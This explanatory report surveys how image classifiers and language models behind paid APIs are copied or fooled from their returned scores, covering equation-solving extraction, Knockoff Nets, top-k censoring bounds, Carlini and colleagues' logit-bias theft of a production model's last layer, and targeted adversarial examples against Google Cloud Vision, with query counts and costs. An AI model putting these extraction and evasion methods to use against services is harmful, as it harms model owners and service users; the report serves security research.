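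For models with more than two classes, Tramèr and colleagues treated the scores as non-linear equations instead of using these ratios. They adjusted a copy's parameters until its scores matched the returned ones. With one query per parameter, 260 on average, this gave perfect copies. The largest model in these tests, which recognised ten handwritten digits from 64 inputs, took 650 queries. With exact scores, using the ratios could have reduced this to 65, since each answer supplies nine equations.

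### What the method recovered from BigML and Amazon

The researchers trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services and then attacked them as customers. Amazon's service used logistic regression. Copying the digit model took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. Copying a model of people's incomes took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, because Amazon sorted the input numbers into ranges and the researchers first had to find where each range ended. Both copies matched the originals on every tested input.

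BigML sold access to decision trees, which have no such equations. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests that ends at a leaf, which has a fixed label and score. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and score to identify the leaf. They changed one input value at a time, and a new label or score meant that the input had reached a different leaf. They mapped all 26 leaves of a credit-rating tree with 1,722 queries. Leaving some input values blank, which BigML allowed, reduced this to 1,150.

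Shortening the list would not have hindered the 1,722-query version, which used only the top label and its score. How well a tree can be copied depends instead on how many of its leaves share a fingerprint. On a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct fingerprints, the copy produced by the same version matched the original on 92% of the test data.

Tramèr and colleagues also used 41,216 queries to copy the softmax face classifier that Fredrikson and colleagues had attacked, which recognized 40 people. Faces rebuilt from the copy looked the same as faces rebuilt from the original's parameters, and the attacker could rebuild all 40 without querying the service again. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that rebuilding all 40 by direct search would take 20 times as many queries, but they counted 20,600 queries per face, which covers only a single step of the search. At roughly 115,000 queries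 per face, direct search would take more than 100 times as many.

Removing all the scores sharply increased the number of queries needed. The attackers had to send inputs close to the boundary between two labels and train a copy on the results. For the two-class models, 827 queries on average produced copies that matched on over 99% of inputs. For the softmax models, a match above 99.9% took 26,000 queries on average. The digit model took 65,000, 100 times as many as with scores. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, copying it would have cost $6.50 instead of seven cents. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average for a 99.2% match, while 5,410 queries with scores gave a match above 99.9%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker who needed that many queries would save money over paying for the service.

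### Counting the equations in a top-5 list

Those experiments compared full score vectors with labels alone and did not test lists that score only some of the classes. An invented example shows how much such a list would hinder an attacker who copies the classifier by solving equations.

Suppose a company wants to recognise 530 people. It takes a public network that turns a photograph into 512 numbers, called features, and trains only a softmax layer on top. The attacker has the same public network, so they know the features of every photograph they send to the service. For each person, the layer has 512 weights and one constant, which makes 513 parameters. Adding the same amounts to everyone's parameters doesn't change any score, so the attacker can set one person's parameters to zero. That leaves 529 × 513 = 271,377 unknowns.

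A full vector gives 529 ratio equations, so 513 queries can be enough. A top-5 list gives only four, and 271,377 divided by four, rounded up, is 67,845. In general:

least number of queries = (n − 1) × (d + 1) / (k − 1)

| Scores returned (k) | Linear equations per answer | Least number of queries | Cost at $0.001 per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 529 | 513 | $0.51 |
| 100 | 99 | 2,742 | $2.74 |
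| 10 | 9 | 30,153 | $30 |
| 5 | 4 | 67,845 | $68 |
| 2 | 1 | 271,377 | $271 |
| 1 | 0 | – | – |

Going from 530 scores to five multiplies the queries by 132, yet the bill is still only $68.

The table counts only linear equations. If the scores sum to one, a top-5 list also reveals the total of the scores it omits, which gives a fifth, non-linear equation. An attacker who fits the parameters by trial and error, as Tramèr and colleagues did, can also use this equation, which lowers the minimum to 54,276. A single score also gives one non-linear equation. With independent logistic scores, every returned score gives a linear equation, so the attacker doesn't need ratios.

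The real number of queries would be higher, mainly because some people appear in the lists more often than others. The ratio equations can determine a person's 513 parameters only if that person appears in at least 513 lists. In 67,845 top-5 lists, each of the 530 people would appear 640 times on average, but Li and colleagues found that more than half of the people in a larger classifier never ranked first for any of 20,000 generated faces. The attacker might recover the parameters for the most frequently returned people but learn little about the rest. A service that lets callers request scores for specific classes, as Clarifai does, removes this obstacle.

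Rounding distorts the logarithms of small scores more than those of large ones. Rounding 0.014 to 0.01 changes the logarithm by 0.34, whereas rounding 0.604 to 0.60 changes it by less than 0.01. Most of the 530 scores in a full vector would round to zero and give no equation. The top five scores are affected less, so rounding reduces the full vector's advantage. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect their attack on softmax models. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did much better than an attack using only labels.

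Recalibrating the scores can also make the equations invalid. If the service passes each score through an undisclosed curve, the logarithms no longer give linear equations until the attacker works out the curve. Dividing all the raw numbers by a constant doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker recovers parameters that are smaller by the same factor and produce the same scores. The method also fails if the company has retrained the public network, because the attacker then doesn't know the features.

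### Training a look-alike

Solving for a network's parameters gets much harder when they sit in many layers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes how to recover two-layer networks from their outputs, but the method needs very precise scores. The paper also proves that some two-layer networks are practically impossible to copy exactly. Such a network can behave unusually on a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and an attacker may have to try almost every input to find that fraction. For images with 256 brightness levels per pixel, a network with only 30 hidden units can require about 256¹⁰ queries, a number with 25 digits.

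Attackers therefore usually train a substitute that gives similar answers, whatever its parameters. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) showed in *Knockoff Nets* that this works with photographs that have little to do with the service's task. The attacker sends a large, varied set of pictures to the service and records the scores. The attacker then takes a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and trains it further to reproduce the scores. For each picture, training reduces the cross-entropy:

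loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + pₙ log qₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the service's scores and q₁ to qₙ are the substitute's. The loss is lowest when each of the substitute's scores equals the service's score for the same person. With the five-person scores (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09), the substitute learns to score the photograph highest for the first person and second highest for the fourth.

If the service returns only the top two scores and the attacker fills the gaps with zeros, the loss is lowest at (0.75, 0, 0, 0.25, 0). The ratio between the first and fourth person is still correct, but the substitute is trained to give the other three people a score of zero. If the service returns only a label, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the substitute is trained to give full confidence to a match that the original classifier scored as uncertain. In the two-score case, an attacker who knows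 that the scores sum to one could avoid part of the error by training the substitute's other three scores to add up to 0.2.

In the conference version of their paper, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) report that Tramèr and colleagues' approach did no better than chance when they tried it with much larger networks. Their own copies did far better. Each copy in the table learned from the full scores for 60,000 random ImageNet pictures.

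| Task | Classes | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Bird species | 200 | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| Stages of an eye disease | 5 | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The bird copy is the most surprising, because only two of the 200 bird classes match an ImageNet category. The substitute learned to recognise species from pictures of other things and scores for how closely each picture resembled every species.

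### Two scores, five scores and a $30 copy

Orekondy and colleagues also tested shorter answers from the classifier of 256 objects. They kept the highest scores and set the rest to zero. The percentages appear to be relative to a copy trained on full vectors:

- With the label alone, the copy kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy, depending on the number of queries.
- With two scores, it kept 91%.
- With five scores, it kept 96%.
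- With all 256 scores rounded to two decimal places, it kept 99%.

Five scores are 2% of the vector, and withholding the other 98% reduced the copy's accuracy by about 4%. In the equation count, by contrast, going from a full vector to five scores multiplied the queries by 132. A trained copy only has to rank the right class first, and the highest scores carry most of the information about that. Still, the top few scores can omit much of the probability. For one of the attacker's pictures, the three highest were floppy disk (0.18), flashlight (0.08) and Pez dispenser (0.07), which left two thirds of the probability with the other 253 classes.

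The attacker can also use the top two scores to choose which pictures to send. Orekondy and colleagues trained a program to favour the kinds of picture for which the top score was much higher than the second, a sign that the picture suited the service's task. For the bird classifier, 10,000 queries chosen this way produced a copy as accurate as 60,000 random ones did. But the attacker's collection in that test included the classifier's own training images, and the gains were small with unrelated collections.

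They then copied a commercial service that describes facial characteristics and charges $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy for as little as $30. The researchers had no access to the company's test data, so they tested the copies against the service's own answers on about 5,000 images, after checking those answers by hand. The service returned a vector of probabilities for each face, so the $30 copy doesn't show what an attacker could do with only 10 or 20 labels out of thousands.

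### Labels instead of full vectors

Atli and colleagues repeated the Knockoff Nets attack and compared full vectors with labels on five classifiers.

| Task | Classes | Original | Copy from full vectors | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
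| Stages of an eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They conclude that receiving only a label hurts the attacker most when the model has many classes, because one label out of 256 leaves out more information than one out of five. They add that the attack would therefore probably work less well on services that return short lists, such as Clarifai, which returns ten labels, or Google, which returns 20 out of more than 10,000.

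That inference goes beyond the experiment, which tested no lists of intermediate length. Orekondy and colleagues' results suggest that most of the loss occurs in going from two scores to none, at least for 256 classes. Neither paper tests whether ten scores out of 10,000 would serve an attacker as well as five out of 256.

The number of classes doesn't fully explain the table either. The copy of the ten-class model lost 17.5 percentage points without scores, while the copy of the 43-class traffic sign model lost less than one. Atli and colleagues describe the loss for all three smaller models as low or zero, which doesn't fit the ten-class result. Traffic signs differ in simple shapes and colours, so labels alone may be enough to learn them, although Atli and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

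Four of the five copies trained on full vectors also did worse here than in Atli and colleagues' main experiment, where the bird copy reached 70.9% and the copy of the ten-class model 88.2%. The eye-disease copy did better. Atli and colleagues don't explain these differences, but some of the harm they attribute to missing scores may come from a weaker set-up that made the copies depend more on each answer.

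### Query images and starting points

A label is most informative when the picture shows something the model was built to recognise. If the attacker sends a photograph of a teapot to a bird classifier, the service must still return a species, and that label alone is nearly arbitrary. The full scores show which species share a colour or an outline with the teapot. This may be why losing the scores degraded the copy of the bird classifier more than the other copies.

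The attacker's choice of pictures matters even when the API returns complete scores. When Atli and colleagues attacked the other four models with photographs of retinas, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy. Even a varied collection can provide few examples of some classes. The classifier of animals and vehicles labelled few of the ImageNet pictures as horses, and the copy recognised 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the original.

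Most of these successes also rely on the original and the copy both starting as networks trained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues attacked a small traffic sign model that its owner had trained from scratch. Even with full score vectors, their copy was 54.5% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the original. Having an unusual model of its own may protect a company more than shortening the score list.

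Some attackers generate their own pictures instead of collecting them. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that these attacks need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. At $0.001 per query, a million queries would cost $1,000.

### Better copies from labels

Later attacks made better use of labels by choosing the pictures more carefully. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained five different networks at once and sent the service the pictures on which the networks' predictions differed most or were least certain. The attack ran in ten rounds and used 30,000 queries, including 3,000 for checking the copies. In some versions, the five networks then labelled some of the remaining ImageNet pictures themselves, but only where all five agreed with at least 90% confidence.

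The table shows the most accurate version for each task. Agreement is the share of test images on which the copy and the original gave the same label.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy of the original | Random pictures, accuracy | Best version, accuracy | Best version, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 92.2% | 75.6% | 83.1% | 84.1% |
| Various objects (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 61.4% | 43.0% | 50.1% | 51.8% |
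| Everyday objects | 256 | 78.4% | 59.0% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.1% | 33.8% | 45.9% | 50.2% |

Even with random pictures, the copy of the bird classifier was almost twice as accurate as the one Atli and colleagues made from labels. The original models were about equally accurate, so the attacker's choice of network and training method must explain much of the difference. The best copy of the everyday-object classifier reached 87% of the original's accuracy without using any scores, but the bird copy reached only 59%. The networks' own labels did not always help, and lowered accuracy for everyday objects by about two points.

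Jindal and colleagues use only labels because, they say, services often return nothing else. The four commercial services described earlier all return scores, and three of them normally return several labels or candidates. An attacker on those services would get more information than in this test, although no one knows how much a top-10 list would help a method this careful.

Few papers have studied that question. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) compares 47 papers on copying image classifiers. It sorts the classifiers' answers into labels, scores and explanations of the prediction, with no separate group for top-k lists. Only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another, because the papers differed in what the attacker knew and what the researchers measured.

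More recent papers mostly use older attacks to test something else. *DeepTracer* (2025) proposes a hidden mark that helps owners recognise stolen copies, and adapts Knockoff Nets and two other attacks to work with labels. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets and a second attack that trains on the returned scores.

### Accuracy and agreement

A copy's apparent success also depends on what the attacker wants it for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of images that the copy labels correctly, from fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the original. Suppose the original labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. A copy that gives all the same labels, including the 20 mistakes, has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A copy that corrects ten of those mistakes but is otherwise identical has 90% accuracy and 90% fidelity.

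Someone who wants to avoid paying for the service would prefer the more accurate copy. Orekondy and colleagues trained a copy on the original's images and scores that was more accurate than the original, at 82.6% against 78.8%. Someone preparing another attack needs a copy that agrees with the original, because an image designed to fool the copy is more likely to fool the original if both make the same mistakes.

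Training a copy that agrees with the original classifier on nearly all inputs is hard, even with plenty of information about the original. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the original's training data and settings, but the best copy still agreed with the original on only 93.4% of inputs.

Both measures compare only the top label, so they can miss errors in the other scores caused by shortening the list. Tramèr and colleagues also used a stricter measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. In the five-person example, a substitute that learned (0.75, 0, 0, 0.25, 0) from the top two scores names the same person as the original, so the two agree perfectly on the label. Its total variation distance is 0.2, which equals the sum of the hidden scores.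 For a substitute that learned (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) from the label alone, the distance is 0.4. An attacker who only wants names can ignore these errors, but they matter to one who wants to use the copy to rebuild a particular photograph.

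## How much a shortened list hides

In the five-person example, the scores from a substitute trained on the top two scores differed from the original's full score vector by a total variation distance of 0.2, exactly the size of the hidden tail. This follows from a general limit on what a top-k output leaves undetermined, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out for language models in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax score for coming next, so the tokens are its classes.

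The formulas hold for any softmax classifier, including one that recognises faces, because the proofs use only softmax and the fact that no hidden score exceeds the smallest one shown. The measurements and the copying experiments apply only to language models.

### The vectors that fit an answer

Many full score vectors can produce the same top-k output, and together they form the set of compatible score vectors. When the five-person classifier returns 0.6 for the first person and 0.2 for the fourth, this set includes the true vector (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09). It also includes (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2), where zero stands for a score too small to matter.

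Nie and colleagues measure the uncertainty as the largest total variation distance between any two vectors in the set. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the vectors' entries, so it is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for vectors with all their probability on different classes. If the uncertainty is 0.2, an attacker who picks any compatible vector is wrong by at most 0.2. The attacker can't guarantee an error below 0.1, because any guess is at least 0.1 from one of the two vectors that are furthest apart.

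### Scores that sum to one

Suppose the service returns ordinary softmax scores. Every compatible vector then has the same shown scores, so two vectors can differ only in how they divide the hidden tail t. The differences between their hidden scores add up to at most t + t, which happens when the two vectors give the tail to entirely different people. Half of that is t:

uncertainty ≤ t = 1 − the sum of the shown scores

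For example, suppose a service that recognizes 530 people returns three scores, 0.62, 0.21 and 0.09. The hidden scores of the other 527 people total 0.08. Any one of them could have all of it, since 0.08 is below the smallest score shown, so the uncertainty is exactly 0.08.

When few classes are hidden, the uncertainty about a hidden score can be smaller than the tail. If the five-person classifier shows 0.6, 0.2 and 0.09, the other two people share the tail of 0.11. Neither can score above 0.09, the lowest score shown, so each must score between 0.02 and 0.09, and the uncertainty is 0.07. If only one score is missing, the attacker can calculate it and the uncertainty is zero.

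Total variation distance gives little weight to the small scores that input reconstruction relies on, so an uncertainty of 0.08 can understate how much is hidden when the API omits 527 of 530 scores. For example, the earlier pair of photographs with identical top-3 outputs had full vectors only 0.003 apart.

### Scores known only by their ratios

A service might instead return unnormalized scores for its top classes, or rescale those classes' probabilities to sum to one. The attacker can then compare the returned scores but can't tell how much probability the hidden classes hold.

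Call the exponential of a raw number its weight. Let Z be the sum of the shown weights, b the smallest of them, and M the number of hidden classes, n − k. Each hidden weight lies between 0 and b, so their total Y lies between 0 and M·b. The hidden tail is Y / (Z + Y), which is largest when every hidden class ties with the last one shown:

largest possible tail = M·b / (Z + M·b)

The largest possible tail is also the uncertainty. Take two compatible vectors with tails t and s, where t is the larger. Their shown scores have the same ratios but add up to 1 − t and 1 − s, so the absolute differences between them total t − s. The absolute differences between the hidden scores total at most t + s. The distance between the vectors is half the sum of these two totals, so it is at most t, which cannot exceed the largest possible tail. The vector with an empty tail and the one with the fullest tail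 are exactly that maximum distance apart.

In the recognition example, suppose 0.62, 0.21 and 0.09 are only relative weights. Z is 0.92 and M·b is 527 × 0.09 = 47.43, so the uncertainty is 47.43 / 48.35, or about 0.98. The first person's true score could be anywhere from 0.013, if all 527 hidden people tie with the third person, to 0.67, if the hidden people all score zero. If the attacker knew the three numbers were true probabilities, the uncertainty would be only 0.08.

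The second extreme is unrealistic for a working face classifier, and an attacker could hedge between the two. Nie and colleagues calculate how well hedging can work, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the cross-entropy loss exceeds its lowest possible value. To guard equally against both extremes here, the attacker would assign about 48% of the probability to the hidden people, which gives a divergence of about 0.65 in either case. If the hidden people all had scores of zero, for instance, the attacker's guess would give each shown person only 52% of their true score. Other compatible vectors can produce a larger divergence, so the worst case is at least 0.65.

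An attacker who knows the public model from which the private one was trained can narrow the range by assuming that training raised no raw number by more than a set amount. In the language-model tests described below, this reduced an uncertainty of 0.908 to between 0.492 and 0.752, depending on the amount assumed. But after heavy retraining, even the loosest assumption was false at 21% of the positions tested. The method also doesn't help when a company adds a new last layer for its own staff, because the public network has no scores for those people.

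Neither formula covers independent scores like those in the providers' object-labelling examples, which have no shared total to divide.

### Copying a skill from 20 scores

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then calculated the uncertainty at 3,200 positions in text. With k = 20, the hidden tail averaged 0.176, so the 20 tokens shown, 0.013% of the vocabulary, held 82% of the probability on average. The worst case if only the ratios were known was 0.908. Showing more scores reduced it slowly, from 0.984 with five to 0.809 with 100.

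The researchers also trained copies, starting from the same public model, to see how much of the mathematics skill they could recover. Recovery is measured on a scale where solving 4.0% of the problems counts as 0% and solving 44.6% counts as 100%. The table also compares each copy with a control copy that learned from Wikipedia text without access to the original. It shows how much closer the copy's scores came to the original's than the control's did. A figure of 100% means the copy's scores were identical to the original's, and a negative figure means they were further away than the control's.

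| What the copy learned from | Text used for training | Gap in scores closed | Skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the original | Wikipedia | 0% | 8.4% |
| Top-k scores, matched directly | Wikipedia | −14% | 27.8% |
| Top-k scores, with limits on the hidden ones | Wikipedia | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| Full score vectors | Wikipedia | 96.9% | 15.3% |
| Top-k scores | mathematics questions | 98.4% | 11.8% |
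| Full score vectors | mathematics questions | 99.0% | 56.5% |
| Generated answers | mathematics questions | – | 96.1% |

On the mathematics questions, withholding all but the top scores reduced the recovered skill from 56.5% to 11.8%, little more than in the control. But 2,000 worked solutions written by the original model were enough to recover nearly all of the skill. An attacker can collect such solutions without seeing any scores, so shortening the list does not stop this kind of copying.

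How closely a copy's scores matched the original's was a poor guide to the copy's skill. One reason is that Nie and colleagues measured closeness on Wikipedia text, even for copies trained on mathematics questions. A copy can match the original almost perfectly on that text and still be unable to solve equations.

Another reason is that mathematics takes many steps, and one wrong token can spoil all the steps that follow. Only the copy trained on generated answers had examples of how the original worked from a question to a solution. The other copies were trained on the original's scores for the text of the questions.

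Errors in the small scores also count heavily in the measure of closeness but may not change which token comes first. In a separate comparison at k = 20, the direct method matched the original's top token 81.0% of the time, while the method with closer full vectors matched it 75.9% of the time. This may explain why the direct method recovered more skill even though its scores were less like the original's.

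The result was different for code. Nie and colleagues trained the same model to write short programs, raising its success rate from 2.0% to 29.0%. Copies recovered 46.3% of this skill from top-k scores and 44.4% from full vectors, a difference well within the variation between runs. Copies made from generated answers again recovered all of it. They conclude that the effect of hiding scores depends on the skill.

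A recognition service answers with a single list, so there are no long answers to collect. Even so, a copy can still be good when the uncertainty is high. The picture whose top three scores were for floppy disk, flashlight and Pez dispenser left an uncertainty of 0.67, but copies of that 256-class model trained on five scores kept 96% of the accuracy.

### Combining answers

The uncertainty formulas apply to one answer at a time. Nie and colleagues prove that a fixed set of separate answers leaves as much uncertainty about each answer as there would be if it were seen alone, provided that nothing links the answers. In practice, the answers are linked because they all come from the same model.

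The last layer of a typical classifier or language model computes all n raw numbers from a smaller set of h features, so every vector of raw numbers is a combination of h basic vectors. For example, suppose h is 2 and an attacker knows two complete vectors for four classes, (1, 0, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 1, −1). If the attacker sees only the first two entries of a third vector, 2 and 3, that vector must be twice the first plus three times the second, so the attacker can calculate that the hidden entries are 7 and 3.

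Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this to recover language models' full output vectors with fewer queries. For a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary and 4,096 features, they estimate that it cuts the queries per vector from 20,000 to 800. The attacker must first collect 4,096 full vectors at the original 20,000 queries each.

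The links extend beyond the last layer. Golowich, Liu and Shetty found a similar structure in the raw numbers a model gives for many prompts and continuations (*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, 2025). They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this structure, but the algorithm needs full vectors.

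By the earlier equation count, an attacker who combines enough top-5 lists can determine a classifier's whole last layer and then calculate any hidden score for a picture they hold.

This helps much less with input reconstruction, where the attacker has a leaked list of scores but not the photograph. Even if the attacker has a perfect copy of a last layer that uses 512 features, the ratios between scores in a top-10 list give only nine linear equations for the photograph's 512 unknown feature values.

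### A setting that revealed hidden scores

An attacker can learn much more if the API lets callers change the scores before it selects the top k. Until March 2024, OpenAI offered such a setting, called logit bias, together with the scores of the top five tokens. Logit bias adds an amount chosen by the caller to a token's raw score, which lets developers encourage or forbid particular words. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to bring hidden tokens into the list.

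For example, the five-person classifier has raw numbers of 2.5, 0, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.6, so a top-2 output normally hides the third person. If a caller could raise the third person's raw number by 10, to 10.2, the list would show the third and first people. The logarithm of the ratio of the third person's score to the first's would be 7.7. Subtracting the added 10 gives −2.3, the true gap between their raw numbers. The first person's normal score is 0.6, so the third person's is 0.6 × exp(−2.3), or 0.06.

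With five scores per answer, each query reveals the scores of four hidden tokens and uses the fifth for comparison. Carlini and colleagues repeated this until they had complete score vectors for many prompts. The number of linearly independent vectors gave them the number of features, h. They also recovered the last layer, apart from an unknown linear transformation of the features.

The researchers tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the right number of features for each. Recovering the last layer cost $4 for ada, which has 1,024 features, and $12 for babbage, which has 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the number of features cost $200 and $800. The researchers did not extract those models' last layers, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000. The method recovers only one layer, and they saw no obvious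 way to extend it to the others.

Returning a single score would not have prevented the attack. Lowering a hidden token's raw number raises the top token's score slightly, because softmax divides both by the same sum. In the five-person example, subtracting 1 from the third person's raw number would raise the first person's score from 0.601 to 0.624, and the size of the rise reveals the third person's score. Carlini and colleagues found this version less precise. They also recovered hidden values without seeing any scores, by finding how large a shift each token needed to become the top one. Their best method without scores took 3.7 queries per token, compared with 0.25 when the API showed five scores.

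### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected providers in December 2023. According to their post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. Both restricted using shifts and returned scores together. The post adds that providers such as Anthropic, which had never offered the setting, were not vulnerable.

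A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that shifts still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned scores. The blog post *llm api probs* also notes that OpenAI now returns scores calculated before any shift. An attacker can therefore no longer use shifted scores, but can still see which token comes first. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much without returned scores.

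Google later went further and returned no token scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked why in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a reply on Google's forum said this was intended for all 3.X models. OpenAI users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* received five scores per token from GPT-5.1 but got server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 for more than one.

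A short list of unaltered scores can reveal something about the model besides the scores themselves. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format a model uses internally from 20 scores in a single answer. The logarithm of each softmax score is the model's raw output shifted by the same constant, so they searched for a constant that turned all 20 logarithms back into numbers the format can represent.

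### What image services offer instead

AWS and Clarifai document their label settings, and none of these lets a caller shift a class's raw score. A caller can change the picture until another label appears, but the new scores describe the changed picture and don't directly give the scores missing from the original picture's list.

Clarifai offers a simpler way to see hidden entries because callers can request scores for classes by name. They can also download the names of all of a model's classes, so an attacker doesn't have to guess them. If the service returns a score for every class requested, an attacker could collect the full vector for a picture in batches, without any shifts or calculations. Amazon lets callers filter results by label or category, but the filter might only remove labels from a list that the service has already shortened.

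Combining answers also requires the model to stay the same between queries. Clarifai's *Advanced Inference Options* says that the company regularly updates its ready-made models, but callers who want consistent results can keep using an earlier version.

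## Fooling Google Cloud Vision with an incomplete score list

Even if a service doesn't let callers shift a class's raw score, they can change the picture until another label scores highest. An attacker can make the service mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people hardly notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Unlike model inversion and extraction, this attack reveals no private images and copies no model, but it depends on the same returned scores.

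The attacker's goal determines how much a short list hinders the attack. In an untargeted attack, any wrong name will do, so the attacker only has to lower the correct class's score. Suya and colleagues point out that this score stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong name, such as "dog" for a photograph of skiers. If "dog" is not on the list, the attacker has no score to improve. The same problem arises in model inversion with a large gallery.

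### Starting from a picture of a dog

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) presented an attack for what they named the partial-information setting, where the attacker sees scores for only the top k classes and the scores need not sum to one. In their survey, Suya and colleagues found no other attack designed for top-k outputs.

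Their solution is to work from the other end. The attacker starts with a photograph of a dog, which the service already labels "dog", and gradually turns it into the photograph of the skiers. Two steps alternate:

1. The attacker limits how far any pixel may differ from the skiers photograph, and tightens this limit as far as possible while "dog" stays on the list.
2. Within the limit, the attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the score for "dog", which makes room for the next tightening.

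Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.30 in the skiers photograph and 0.90 in the dog photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.5 moves it to 0.80, the nearest permitted value. A limit of 0.2 moves it to 0.50, and a limit of 0.05 moves it to 0.35. At that last limit, the picture looks like the skiers, but many small differences keep the score for "dog" high. If the attacker can't keep "dog" on the list, they loosen the limit and then tighten it in smaller steps.

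For the second step, the attacker needs to know which changes raise the score. Ilyas and colleagues note that testing every colour value of a 299 × 299 image separately would take 536,406 queries for a single step. They instead use the method that DarkerBB later applied to eigenface weights. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to one copy of the picture, subtracts it from another, and compares the two scores for "dog". Averaging a few dozen such comparisons gives a rough estimate of how to change all the pixels at once.

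The comparison works with any score that rises as the service becomes more confident, so the scores don't have to sum to one.

### One score compared with a thousand

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attacks on Inception-v3, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They chose a random target class for each photograph and allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.05. The first two rows of the table cover 1,000 photographs each, and the last row covers 100. The costs assume a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, which Ilyas and colleagues cite for Clarifai.

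| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost of a median attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the classifier returned only one of its 1,000 scores, the attack needed about four times as many queries, and its success rate fell by less than six percentage points. Withholding that score too multiplied the number of queries by another 54.

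Most of that second increase comes from how the attack replaces the missing score. The attacker sends noisy copies of the picture and counts how often the target label still appears, much as Ye and Zhu later did for inversion. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies for each estimate, so each one took 50 queries, whereas reading the score directly had taken one.

Ilyas and colleagues define label-only more broadly than this report has so far, including ranked lists of labels without scores, such as those in photo-tagging apps. With a ranking, the attacker can try to raise the target's place. For a list of five labels, they would give the target three points for second place and none for fifth, then average the points over the noisy copies. They ran the test with only one label, so it doesn't show how much a ranking helps. They also didn't test lists of five or ten scores. A longer list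 should make the attack easier because the target could drop to a lower place during the attack, although it would still have to end in first place.

### Skiers labelled as a dog

Google Cloud Vision was harder to attack than the laboratory network because Google published no complete list of its labels, the number of labels varied from picture to picture, and the scores were neither probabilities nor raw numbers. Ilyas and colleagues still produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The service's labels for the original photograph included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog".

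The service also returned "dog like mammal" (87%), "snow" (84%), "arctic" (70%), "winter" (67%) and four other labels. The nine scores add up to 634%, so they did not come from a softmax. Most of the labels still suited the snowy scene, so the attack had put "dog" at the top without removing everything else.

This is a single example, and Ilyas and colleagues give no success rate or query count for the live service. They also allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, twice the laboratory limit. The example shows that a targeted attack on Google's service was possible, but the figures in the table may not apply there.

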